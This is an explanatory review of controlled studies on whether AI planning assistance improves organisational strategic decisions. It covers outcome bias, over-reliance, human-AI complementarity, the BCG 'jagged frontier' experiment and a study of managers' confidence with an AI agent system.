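# Does AI planning assistance improve strategic decisions in organisations? Evidence from controlled studies

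## What is being tested when people plan with AI

AI planning assistance is the use of artificial intelligence to help people draw up, criticise and choose courses of action for an organisation. The AI is now usually a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that responds to requests in ordinary language. Managers use such systems when deciding, for example, whether to launch a product or buy a competitor. Since about 2023, researchers in management, economics and computer science have run experiments to find out whether people decide better with this help than without it.

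It is uncertain how much strategy firms already make with AI. In a survey by IBM, which sells AI systems, 64% of 2,000 chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions on AI-generated input, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). Actual use looks more modest. *Leaders use AI mainly for routine tasks, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 British and American leaders by General Assembly, a training company, and its partner EZRA, in which 69% used AI to search for information and only 27% used it for scenario planning. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's own records, found that six months after the average firm adopts ChatGPT Enterprise, executives make up about a tenth of the firm's weekly users and send fewer messages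 than their colleagues.

### Strategic decisions

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe strategic decisions as commitments of resources that shape long-term performance, and give five reasons they are hard. Their parts depend on one another, the stakes are high, the commitments are partly irreversible, feedback is late and noisy, and no clear precedent or rule applies. Entering a new market, for example, has all five features.

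Scholars disagree about which feature is essential to a strategic decision. Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices sufficient to guide all the others well. In his mathematical model, irreversibility always makes having a strategy more valuable but does not necessarily make a decision more strategic. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, an essay in the journal Strategy Science, emphasises a decision's interdependence with the firm's other current decisions, the decisions of other economic actors, and later choices. Market entry is strategic on any of these accounts because it settles much about pricing and hiring, provokes rivals, and opens or closes later moves. Uncertainty and delay are the main obstacles to testing planning help because they make answers hard to score.

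### What the help consists of

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, illustrated AI planning help by having GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, apply tools that business schools already teach. They asked it for three events that could make business schools obsolete, and then for a plan to thrive in one of them, a world in which advanced AI offers personalised teaching. The plan had six points, including partnerships with AI companies. They also had GPT-4 carry out a Five Forces analysis, a standard review of the competitive pressures on an industry. GPT-4 also played devil's advocate against a school's plan for spending a billion-dollar gift and raised 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current trends could soon be out of date. Csaszar and colleagues judged most of the scenarios and recommendations similar to what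 an MBA student could produce.

Managers can also use AI to forecast, for instance to estimate demand if present trends continue, or go further and have it recommend one plan. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a special issue of Strategy Science, sorts uses of AI into four tiers by how much discretion the organisation gives it. In the lowest tier, AI gathers and summarises information, as an analyst would. In the second, it proposes options, as an associate would, and people make the decision. In the third, it makes recurring decisions, such as price changes, within set limits. In the highest, it has the authority of a chief executive. Planning assistance belongs to the two lower tiers. Even there the kind of help matters, because a manager given ten options still has to choose among them, while a manager given a single recommendation with reasons only has to accept or reject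 it.

### From recommendation to outcome

In an invented example, the managing director of a Swedish firm that makes bakery ovens must decide whether to enter Poland. The firm could build a sales and service network there at once. On the best estimate anyone could make beforehand, this has a 30% chance of earning 10 million euros and a 70% chance of losing 6 million, an average loss of 1.2 million. The firm could instead pay 0.5 million for a trial with a local distributor and build the network only if bakeries buy the ovens. If the trial gives a reliable answer and the delay costs nothing, this plan is worth 2.5 million on average, which is a 30% chance of 10 million minus the cost of the trial. Staying out of Poland is worth zero. If the director asks an AI system for help, there are five steps between the question and the firm's eventual financial results, and the help can do good or harm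 at each step.

The chain starts with the AI's recommendation. The system may suggest the distributor trial, which the director had not thought of. Or it may produce a fluent case for building at once that relies on old market figures and leaves out the fact that the firm's only two service engineers refuse to travel, because nobody typed it in.

The director then writes a *plan*, which is a proposed course of action with its reasons, whether written by a person, an AI or both. She may copy the recommendation or subject it to *human review*, in which a person checks, edits, approves or rejects an AI-written plan before it takes effect. Her review can fix problems in the plan because she knows about the engineers. But if she cuts the trial because it seems timid, she turns a plan worth 2.5 million into one that loses 1.2 million. These figures express *plan quality*, which is how good the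 plan would be if the firm carried it out as written, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone follows it.

The board then makes its choice. A well-organised document can help the board see the real trade-off, but its polish can also lead tired members to approve a weak plan. *Decision quality* is how good the final choice was, given what the board could have known at the time.

At the next stage, execution, an AI-written schedule with dates and named people may make the plan easier to carry out, but staff may put less effort into a plan that none of them worked out. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, who saw a risk that material from a language model weakens people's sense of owning a strategy.

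The last link is the *outcome*, which is what happened afterwards, such as profit or survival. It depends on execution and luck as well as on the decision. AI can still help at this stage, for example by flagging weak orders early enough to limit a loss. It can also hurt in a way that no single firm would notice. If three rivals take the same advice from the same system, they may all enter the Polish market at the same time, and none may earn much.

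Suppose the board rejects the trial, builds the network at once and earns its 10 million. The decision was still poor, because building at once would lose money in seven out of ten such cases and the trial was a better option. Running the trial would be a sound decision even though the firm would lose half a million if the bakeries did not buy.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions, including the relevant probabilities, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a physician performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched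 pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students rated both versions the same in 46% of comparisons. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, found the same tendency.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes can hint at what the decision maker knew, when the person judging the decision has no better way to find out, and that outcomes over a run of similar decisions can correct beliefs about the odds. Researchers could learn a good deal about the AI from the average results of several hundred ventures, half of them with AI help, but almost nothing from one Polish venture. Such results are seldom available quickly in strategy. For the most novel strategies, according to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the evidence may take years to arrive, and it may never arrive if the firm does not pursue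 the plan. Researchers therefore often rate the plan itself.

### Good plans ignored and bad plans obeyed

*Compliance* is the degree to which people adopt and carry out a recommended plan. Whether high compliance is good depends on the plan. *Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. If the AI recommends the distributor trial and the board turns it down out of distrust of machines, plan quality is high, but compliance is zero and the decision is poor. *Over-reliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong. If the AI recommends building at once and the board does so, compliance is complete, but the decision is again poor. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, or to miss what it leaves out.

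A board should have *discrimination*, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. It shows this ability by adopting good recommendations more often than bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counts reliance as appropriate only when people can make that distinction and act on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes between the loss from following AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

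A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Two boards each receive 20 recommendations, ten good and ten bad. The first board follows nine of the good ones and nine of the bad ones, while the second follows nine good ones and three bad ones. The first board complies more often, 18 times against 12, but shows no discrimination because it follows bad advice as often as good. A third board that approves everything decides well ten times out of 20. If a better AI then gives it 18 good recommendations out of 20, it decides well 18 times, although its members are no better at judging advice. An improvement in decisions alone therefore doesn't show whether people judged the advice well or just received better advice.

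### Three ways of deciding

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among listed American companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, while the median non-adopter had about $210 million. If the adopters later do better, their size or management may be the reason. *Random assignment* deals with this problem by having a computer decide at random who gets the AI. The groups, or *arms*, of the experiment then differ beforehand only by chance, and these differences shrink as the number of participants grows. Allen and McDonald recount that Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked on product innovation problems with or without GPT-4. Random assignment determines only who has access to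 the AI, however. Participants still choose whether to follow its advice, so those who follow it may also differ in other ways from those who refuse, and comparing them would be misleading too.

A complete study compares three ways of deciding. In the *human-alone* arm, the oven maker's director and board decide about Poland unaided. In the *human-with-AI* arm, they decide with the AI's recommendation. In the *AI-alone* arm, no human edits the AI's plan or choice, and the researchers can score it without any firm acting on it.

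The first two arms are enough to show whether people decide better with AI than without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls this improvement human augmentation, and reserves the word synergy for a combination that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Many other authors call synergy *complementarity*, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures as the amount by which joint accuracy exceeds the better of the two separate accuracies. Suppose the director alone is right about 60 market entries in 100, the AI alone about 75, and the two together about 70. The AI has improved her decisions, but the firm would do better using the AI alone. A joint score of 80 would be complementarity. She and the AI might reach it by catching each other's errors, or by arriving at an answer neither began with, a possibility that *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in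 Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes in its account. In the Polish case, that answer could be licensing the oven design to a local manufacturer.

Few studies compare people working with AI against AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those effects included an AI-alone comparison. Across all the effects, people with AI did better on average than people without it, but in those 171, people with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

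### Laboratory tasks, simulations and field experiments

Laboratory tasks give researchers the most control. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers in which participants assessed loan applications, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or chose medicines for imaginary aliens. When a task has a known right answer, researchers can plant wrong advice and count who takes it, so they can directly measure whether people over-rely on AI and how well they tell good advice from bad. However, Lai and colleagues warn that results from artificial tasks may not generalise to real applications, and few of the tasks in their survey resemble a strategic decision involving a board, a budget and a competitor.

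Business simulations require players to commit resources and wait for the results. In Back Bay Battery, the teaching game that Allen and McDonald used, the player runs a battery maker for up to eight simulated years and divides a limited research budget between an established technology, which starts with about 80% of revenue, and a new one. Sales of the old product fall around the fourth year, largely regardless of what the player does, and money put into the new technology pays back only after several years, if at all. The same decisions always give the same results, so researchers can run the game hundreds of times and know that any differences in results come from the decisions. Researchers still have to choose how to score performance. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, and they note that the score is sensitive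 to those weights. They compared AI alone with the past results of 249 MBA students, but did not test students who had AI help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a simulation tests performance against payoffs its designers have already fixed, which is different from foresight about outcomes that are still open.

Field experiments study people who do the work for a living, but they differ in what they measure. At Procter & Gamble, independent experts rated the solutions, so the experiment assessed the plans but not how they fared in the market. Otis and colleagues studied how the businesses of entrepreneurs in Kenya performed, and Chatterji and colleagues cite their experiment among the evidence that the effect of AI depends on the worker, the task and what people do with the output. A trial that tracks business performance covers all five links,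 including execution and luck, so its result is hard to trace to any one of them. If the AI-advised firms earn no more than the others, the advice may have been poor, or the firms may not have followed good advice.

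## Four views on whether AI planning help improves decisions

Strategy scholars disagree about what controlled studies of AI planning help will find. Some expect better decisions, because AI lets planners weigh more options and hear more opinions. Others expect better-looking plans and more confident planners, but no better choices. Many expect gains on some tasks and losses on others, depending on the tool and on who uses it. A fourth view is that certain decisions should be left to the AI, because a human reviewer will overturn more good judgements than bad ones. These views overlap, and scholars disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind.

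### Two ladders

The introductory essay *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which Csaszar wrote with Lee, Zemsky and Zenger, sorts those tasks in two ways. Its *causal ladder* ranks them by the depth of reasoning they demand. It extends a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished reasoning from observed patterns, reasoning about the effects of an action, and reasoning about what would have happened under a different one. The essay adds a level for cases in which the strategist has to invent the causal model itself. For the oven maker, the levels might look like this:

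| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if present trends continue? | Forecast next year's orders from Swedish bakeries |
| 2 | What happens if we take a familiar action? | Estimate the effect of another 5% discount |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Judge whether a rival's experience in Czechia is a guide to Poland |
| 4 | What new model would make a desired future possible? | Work out how to earn money from each loaf baked instead of each oven sold |

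A forecast of orders can be accurate even if nobody knows why orders are rising. To estimate a discount's effect, the firm must also check whether the bakeries that took it would have bought anyway. At level 3, the firm has no experience of its own and must judge whether someone else's experience applies to its own case. At level 4, almost no relevant data exist, because the firm could get them only by launching the plan.

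The *delegation ladder* ranks AI roles by how much discretion they carry, from analyst to chief executive. According to the essay, organisations will move up it when they have proof that the AI performs well, whatever kind of reasoning it uses. How fast they move depends on whether they can score decisions credibly and repeatedly, limit or reverse the damage from a mistake, define a good result without inviting people to game the measure, and hold somebody responsible. Weekly pricing of spare parts could meet all four conditions. Entry into Poland is much harder to score or reverse, although the distributor trial would limit the loss.

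A task can rank high on one scale and low on the other. The essay leaves open whether AI will take over more strategic work by learning to reason about causes or by scoring well in some other way.

### AI widens the search

Csaszar and colleagues start from *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide within tight limits of attention, memory and time. Managers therefore look at a few options and settle for one that seems good enough. AI could loosen these limits in three of the processes firms use to make strategy.

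AI could help with search, the generation and trying out of alternatives. A company planning a new product could have AI produce and assess hundreds of ideas, and its managers could then choose among the best. AI could also help with representation, the simplified model of a problem that a strategist reasons with. Csaszar and colleagues suspect that the Five Forces framework has only five forces because people would struggle with many more, a limit that AI may not share. AI also makes it easy to swap one representation for another. They recall how Merrill Lynch reimagined a bank as something like a supermarket, and suggest that a manager could now try dozens of such comparisons with a few prompts.

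The last process is aggregation, which combines several fallible judgements into a better one. A firm could consult a "virtual crowd" of simulated customers or experts. This might also avoid some common problems with meetings, where managers play down bad news and promote their own projects.

In a scholarly debate titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar says it is a caricature to picture a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do. The stronger proposal is a system of several AI agents in which one drafts a plan, another criticises it, and others simulate competitors and customers, over repeated rounds. Chess programs are a precedent, since they combine a fairly rough way of scoring positions with a search through billions of moves.

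Considering more plans helps more when the manager can estimate their worth accurately. Suppose estimated and true worth follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, and the manager picks the plan with the highest estimate. With *n* plans, the chosen one is on average *r* × *m* standard deviations better in true worth than a random one, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For ten plans *m* is about 1.54, and for a hundred it is about 2.51. With *r* at 0.5, going from ten plans to a hundred raises the expected gain from 0.77 to 1.25. Keeping ten plans and raising *r* to 0.8 gives almost the same gain, 1.23. If *r* is zero, considering more plans gives no expected gain.

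Csaszar and colleagues thought that AI at its 2024 level would speed up the search for strategies but might not improve their quality or variety, since firms could cluster around familiar and mediocre ideas. Models have improved greatly since then, and the more hopeful half of their analysis concerns stronger systems. They warn that even with those systems, better plans may not bring higher profits if competitors plan better too.

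Csaszar turns the argument into testable propositions. People with AI should outperform people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes. Systems that debate and filter their own proposals should outperform a single prompt. Large-scale search should find options that human teams overlook. These propositions cover every level of the causal ladder but mostly the lower tiers of the delegation ladder, because Csaszar expects people and AI to make strategy together for the foreseeable future.

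### AI adds polish more than judgement

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that strategy requires a belief about something that does not yet exist and a causal theory of how to bring it about. They call the gap between such a belief and the existing evidence a *data-belief asymmetry*. The theory guides which experiments to run, and the experiments produce new data. Felin and Holweg therefore reject the premise that deciding is a form of information processing. A language model learns which words go together in text that people have already written, so they argue that its output roughly reflects what people already know.

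Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that human flight was impossible. Lord Kelvin also ruled out heavier-than-air flying machines. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large audiences, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They argue that anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up, and that a system that learns from the written record would have predicted failure.

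Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the improbable belief turned out to be true. Many improbable beliefs are wrong, and Felin and Holweg's theory gives a board little help in telling which ones are true before it has paid for the experiment. Lakhani, a Harvard professor who took part in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate, adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier aviation research. He thinks that most strategy recombines existing knowledge, and that AI should be compared with fallible human experts, since executives seldom apply pure causal logic either.

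McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, gives a more mechanical version of the objection. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and it learns what is likely from how often patterns occur in its training text, so rare ideas get very low probabilities and almost never appear. McBride cites experiments from 2023 in which models could shift every letter of a text by 13 places, a common puzzle code, but failed with shifts of two or eight places, which follow the same rule but have far fewer examples.

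McBride applies the argument to strategy using the example of the iPhone. In 2006 the industry believed that a smartphone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, increasingly, a 3G connection. Apple rejected all five beliefs. McBride argues that a model trained on text from 2006 would have proposed a better BlackBerry. A user could tell the model to reject a common belief, but would have to know which one. And if competitors all ask similar models, they will all get the same conventional advice.

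McBride then concluded that language models with their present architecture will never make scientific breakthroughs. This has proved wrong in mathematics, where AI systems had by late 2026 proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and that weakens the argument from architecture. It does less to weaken two other parts of the case. The first is that a computer can check a proof quickly, but a firm may have to launch a strategy to learn whether it works. The second is that much of what strategists know, such as whom to trust or what a chief executive senses about a market, never appears in training text.

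The claim about confidence comes from research on over-reliance. Evans, a sociologist in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate, says that commercial AI systems consider several perspectives internally but present a single polished answer. In experiments by his group, people who received one credible-sounding recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. Csaszar shares part of this worry, warning that fluent models could leave people "sleepwalking through critical decisions".

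If these critics are right, judges will rate AI-assisted plans more highly and planners will feel more confident in them, but the decisions will turn out no better, and plans from different firms will become more alike. Felin points to a 2025 study by Bonelli in which venture capitalists who adopted data-driven tools shifted towards start-ups that resembled past successes. The objection applies mainly to the top of the causal ladder. McBride thinks models are good at summarising evidence, applying standard frameworks and suggesting ordinary options such as a loyalty scheme, and that they can handle most strategic tasks.

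### The effect depends on tool, task and user

Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that it improves people's work on tasks where it is strong, but careless use makes their work worse on tasks where it is weak. Lakhani, a member of the team, reports in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate that consultants using GPT-4 performed 40% better on tasks inside the frontier and 20% worse on tasks outside it. An average over both kinds of task could be near zero even though both effects are large.

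This view yields predictions only if there is a way to tell beforehand which side a task lies on. Sako, another participant in the debate, takes one from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A task is easy for AI to learn if there is a simple link between an action and a reliable, observable outcome, and hard if the right action depends on a lot of context or requires new problem-solving. Sako expects strategists with AI to outperform those without it only on well-understood problems that are easy for AI to learn. People would still frame the problem and make judgements that fit a particular firm.

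The design of the tool may matter as much. Camuffo and colleagues built Aristotle, a system of several AI agents that helps planners form and test a theory of their business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* summarises their finding as a contrast between a "copilot", which guides the user through the work, and a general chatbot. By this account, the type of tool determines whether people evaluate critically or delegate passively, and it affects their confidence and how they revise their beliefs. Evans also reports that people judged information better when they watched AIs with opposing biases argue, although they were less confident when the AIs were opinionated.

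The benefit of AI planning help may also depend on the user. In the experiment by Csaszar and colleagues, GPT-3.5's plans scored higher than those of applicants a start-up accelerator had rejected, but no higher than those of applicants it had accepted. Weaker planners may therefore have more to gain. Users also differ in what they can tell the system. Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist at the time of the debate, notes that common AI tools have little access to the context that strategy requires, such as a firm's capabilities and competitors.

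So the effect in experiments should vary with the task, the interface and the planner's skill, and should sometimes change sign. This view risks explaining any result after the fact, because whenever help fails, the task can be said to have been outside the frontier. Only studies that classify the tasks in advance can avoid this. The frontier also moves with each generation of models, so a model of late 2026 may help with a task on which GPT-4 did harm in 2023. Sako's distinction suggests that AI is more useful at levels 1 and 2 of the causal ladder, where firms have data on familiar actions. A tool like Aristotle is meant to make AI useful at level 4.

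### Some judgements are better delegated

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for delegation in 2018, saying, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." He was speaking of algorithms in general and did not single out strategy. Felin and Holweg quote the remark to dispute it.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* gives three reasons why AI might make better strategic forecasts than people. It can combine many weak signals at once, it draws on far more cases than any manager has seen, and it is consistent, whereas the same person often answers the same question differently on different days. Removing this inconsistency can improve accuracy considerably, even if the underlying judgement is no better. In the study's forecasting tournament, no combination of people and AI beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. This result concerns predicting which ventures will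 succeed, which is a narrower task than deciding what a firm should do.

A reviewer who overrules the AI can reduce the number of correct decisions. If the director is right on 60 of 100 market entries, the AI is right on 75, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 45 times and both wrong 10 times. They will disagree in the other 45 cases, and the AI will be right in 30 of them. If the director always overrules the AI when they disagree, the firm makes 60 correct decisions. If she overrules it in a random half of those cases, the firm makes 67 or 68. To improve on 75, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI, but she is right in only a third of all their disagreements.

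She may still manage it if she knows when to step in. Suppose she overrules the AI only in ten cases where she has information it lacks, such as the service engineers' refusal to travel, and is right in eight. The firm then makes 81 good decisions. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest where the AI has all the relevant information and the reviewer has no special reason to differ.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* adds an institutional argument. In financial trading, once firms had a measure showing that machines did better, competition led them to delegate decisions to machines fairly quickly. Strategy has slower feedback and vaguer goals, so Csaszar expects delegation to come first where performance is easy to measure, even if the reasoning is shallow. This suggests that delegation would start with recurring decisions within set limits, the third tier of the delegation ladder. Csaszar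 would keep human oversight of decisions with high stakes and weak feedback.

Hullman, a computer scientist in the *Can AI Do Strategy?* debate, objects to delegation because a firm works out its goals while it makes its strategy, so people must keep checking that the plan still represents what they want. Chatterji thinks a human will have to answer for the result in any case. If the case for delegation is right, then in an experiment with an AI-alone arm, the AI's unedited choices should do at least as well as the reviewed ones, and human changes should lower quality on average.

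### What evidence can decide

Experiments cannot settle all of this. Whether a person ought to be responsible for closing a factory is a question of principle, which Sako rightly separates from the question of who performs better. Some of the quarrel is also about the word "strategy", since anyone who reserves it for level 4 will find that AI does little of it. But on five points the views lead to different expectations that researchers can check:

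1. *Whether rated quality is real quality.* Those who expect AI to widen the search cite investors' ratings of AI-written plans as early support. Their critics reply that judges may reward fluent and conventional plans. Agreement between AI and expert judges does not help much, because, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* points out, both may share the same biases. Researchers need to compare ratings with later outcomes, or with payoffs that the judges cannot see.

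2. *What AI does to planners' thinking.* It could lead them to consider more options and more causes, or it could give everyone the same longer list. To find out, researchers have to compare plans across people as well as count the ideas in each one. They also need to check depth, since a planner who lists twelve factors may understand none of them well.

3. *Whether people filter advice.* A wider choice of plans is valuable only to somebody who can pick out the good ones. Research on automation bias suggests that people often fail to do so, while Camuffo and colleagues' work suggests that a better interface can change this. An experiment can test both claims by giving people good and bad recommendations in different formats and recording which they adopt.

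4. *Whether human review adds anything.* The case for delegation predicts that editing makes good AI plans worse. Hullman and Sako expect people to contribute context and judgement that the AI lacks. The test is to score the same plans before and after review, with reviewers who have the kind of private knowledge that real managers have.

5. *Whether results follow.* Better plans could raise profits, or competitors with the same tools could compete the gains away. Csaszar and colleagues expect lasting advantages to depend on how fast AI improves and on what else a firm owns, such as patents or a brand. A trial that gives AI to a few firms in a market may therefore find a benefit that would shrink if every firm had it.

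## Does a plan that experts rate higher lead to a better decision?

Researchers can tell whether a highly rated plan is a good one only if they know the right answer. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, ran an experiment that included a strategy problem with a known answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who helped design it, published the results in Organization Science as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

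### Better prose and worse answers

The participants were 758 early-career BCG consultants, whose performance in the study counted towards their annual bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to a product-development exercise and the other 373 to a strategy case. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly split each group into three arms. One had no AI, one had GPT-4 (the version available at the end of April 2023), and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

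The product-development consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it from first idea to launch. They completed up to 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 handled such tasks well with simple prompts. Three MBA students scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The average score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and training. Consultants with AI also finished more of the tasks (91% to 93%, against 82%) and reached the last one about a quarter faster. Those who had done worst on the opening exercise gained most, but the better half gained too.

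In the strategy case, the chief executive of a clothing company wanted to know which of its three brands to invest in to raise revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and they wrote a recommendation with suggested actions. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. The team chose this case because GPT-4 got it wrong when given only the instructions, the data and the interviews.

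BCG consultants then marked whether each recommendation named the right brand. Separately, a group of BCG consultants who had not taken part and a group of business students scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each one was. The team did not tell these graders which brand was right.

| Arm | Chose the right brand | Coherence score (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
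| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

The groups rank in opposite orders on the quality of their text and the correctness of their recommendations. Consultants who used GPT-4 with training scored 25% higher on their text than unaided consultants, but two in five of them recommended the wrong brand. If only the text had been scored, GPT-4 with training would have looked like the best way to work. The harm from GPT-4 itself is well established. The extra harm from training is less certain, because its *p-value* is 0.08, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if training made no difference.

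Among consultants without AI, graders gave right answers an average score of 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33. But among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who used GPT-4 scored about 1.8 points higher than those without AI, and those who also received training scored about 1.4 points higher. Wrong recommendations written with AI therefore scored around 7, roughly a point more than right ones written without it. This comparison is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, and some of those who got it wrong with AI would have got it right alone.

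The unaided scores suggest that a correct answer is worth about 0.6 points. At that rate, the lower share of correct answers should have cut the average score by about 0.09 points with GPT-4 and 0.15 with training. Instead, the average rose by 1.05 and 1.47 points, so whatever AI did to the writing raised scores about ten times as much as the drop in correct answers should have lowered them.

The team had asked the graders about coherence, which they may have judged accurately. Experts with the interview notes and an afternoon to study them might have caught the mistake. The experiment also used only one such case, which the team had picked because GPT-4 failed at it, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how often AI misleads planners. The case does show that a recommendation can become more convincing and less correct at the same time, and that readers who don't know the answer may not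 notice.

This makes the gains on the shoe exercise harder to interpret. For some questions, participants wrote text such as a slogan or a press release, which largely succeeds if readers like it. But they also had to choose which of ten shoes to develop. Nobody made or sold the shoes, so a high score for their reasons is weak evidence that they chose well.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI-generated text did not systematically mislead their graders. They had design students with experience in footwear score all 18 questions again, and the gains were even larger, at 1.61 and 1.75 points. Adjusting for spelling and grammar mistakes made no difference. These checks make it unlikely that the gains arose because the MBA students who did the original scoring knew little about shoes or were impressed by good spelling. They don't rule out that well-organised, confident prose impresses every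 kind of reader. When design students scored the shoe ideas one at a time for creativity alone, the advantage of AI shrank to between 12% and 14%, from 30% and 34% in the main analysis. This may be partly because the criterion was narrower and partly because the graders no longer saw the surrounding text. The researchers accept that biased scoring is a key limitation of their study.

### More confidence with or without a better plan

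Unlike the consultants, the 976 managers in *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) had to say how likely their recommendations were to succeed. The study compared their answers with experts' ratings. It took place in December 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The managers lived in Britain or the United States and had an average of four years of managerial experience.

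All participants watched a three-minute video about basing strategy on an explicit theory of cause and effect. Each then wrote at least 250 words on how to found a technology company that would make money and, within five years, halve the food that restaurants waste. They estimated their chance of success from 0% to 100% and rated their confidence in the theory from 1 to 7, then revised the text and gave both figures again. For the revision, 328 people worked alone, 322 could chat with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, and 326 could chat with a cut-down version of Aristotle.

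This version had three agents, all running on GPT-4o. One passed each message either to an agent that drafted theories with explicit causes or to one that explained the method. The full system has ten agents, including some that help users define the problem and test their assumptions. Participants in both AI arms saw the same chat window under the name "Aristotle", so any difference between the arms should come from how the system worked, not from participants' expectations. The test was deliberately made hard for Aristotle by using a fairly simple problem, online participants and a minimal version, so a poor result would not show that the full system is ineffective.

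Two experts in strategy and entrepreneurship rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which arm each text came from or whether it was a first or revised version. General AI raised rated quality by 0.26 points more than working alone did (p = 0.006), or about a fifth of a *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. General AI also raised the experts' estimates of the chance of success by 6.2 percentage points. The agent system did not reliably change either figure.

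Managers who used the agent system became more optimistic about their plans, although the experts considered those plans no better. On average, managers initially estimated a 63% chance of success, and those who revised alone raised their estimate by about 5 percentage points. The rise was 1.7 points larger with general AI (p = 0.057) and 3.3 points larger with the agent system (p < 0.001). Confidence, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.2 points more in both AI groups than among managers who revised alone.

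Camuffo and colleagues suggest that people leave the thinking to an AI when one is available, a tendency psychologists call cognitive miserliness. The chat logs partly support this. The 603 people whose messages they analysed sent an average of 2.1 each, and 39% sent just one. Many of those single messages asked the AI to do the whole task.

The rating method could also explain part of the result. The experts scored novelty, feasibility, environmental impact and financial impact, then rated overall quality based on those four. They did not score the clarity of causal reasoning, which the agents should improve. If the agent system produced clearer theories about the same business ideas, the ratings might not have reflected it.

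Two accounts of the study also differ on the average result for general AI. The published article reports the gain of 0.26, while an abstract in the repository of Bocconi University, where Camuffo and colleagues work, reports that neither kind of AI raised the quality of the plans. The article deserves more weight because it includes full tables, but the discrepancy calls for some caution.

### Experienced managers and PhD holders

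The published abstract emphasises differences between users. It reports that experienced managers improved their plans "without confidence inflation", while highly educated managers became more confident without improving. The table gives the effects of each AI system compared with working alone, with an asterisk marking p-values below 0.05.

| Group | People | General AI: expert-rated quality | Agents: expert-rated quality | General AI: own estimate of success | Agents: own estimate of success |
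|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 976 | +0.26* | −0.03 | +1.7 | +3.3* |
| Ten or more years as a manager | 184 | +0.20 | +0.42* | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Fewer than ten years | 792 | +0.29* | −0.13 | +2.5* | +3.3* |
| PhD holders | 113 | +0.55 | +0.16 | +4.7* | +8.4* |

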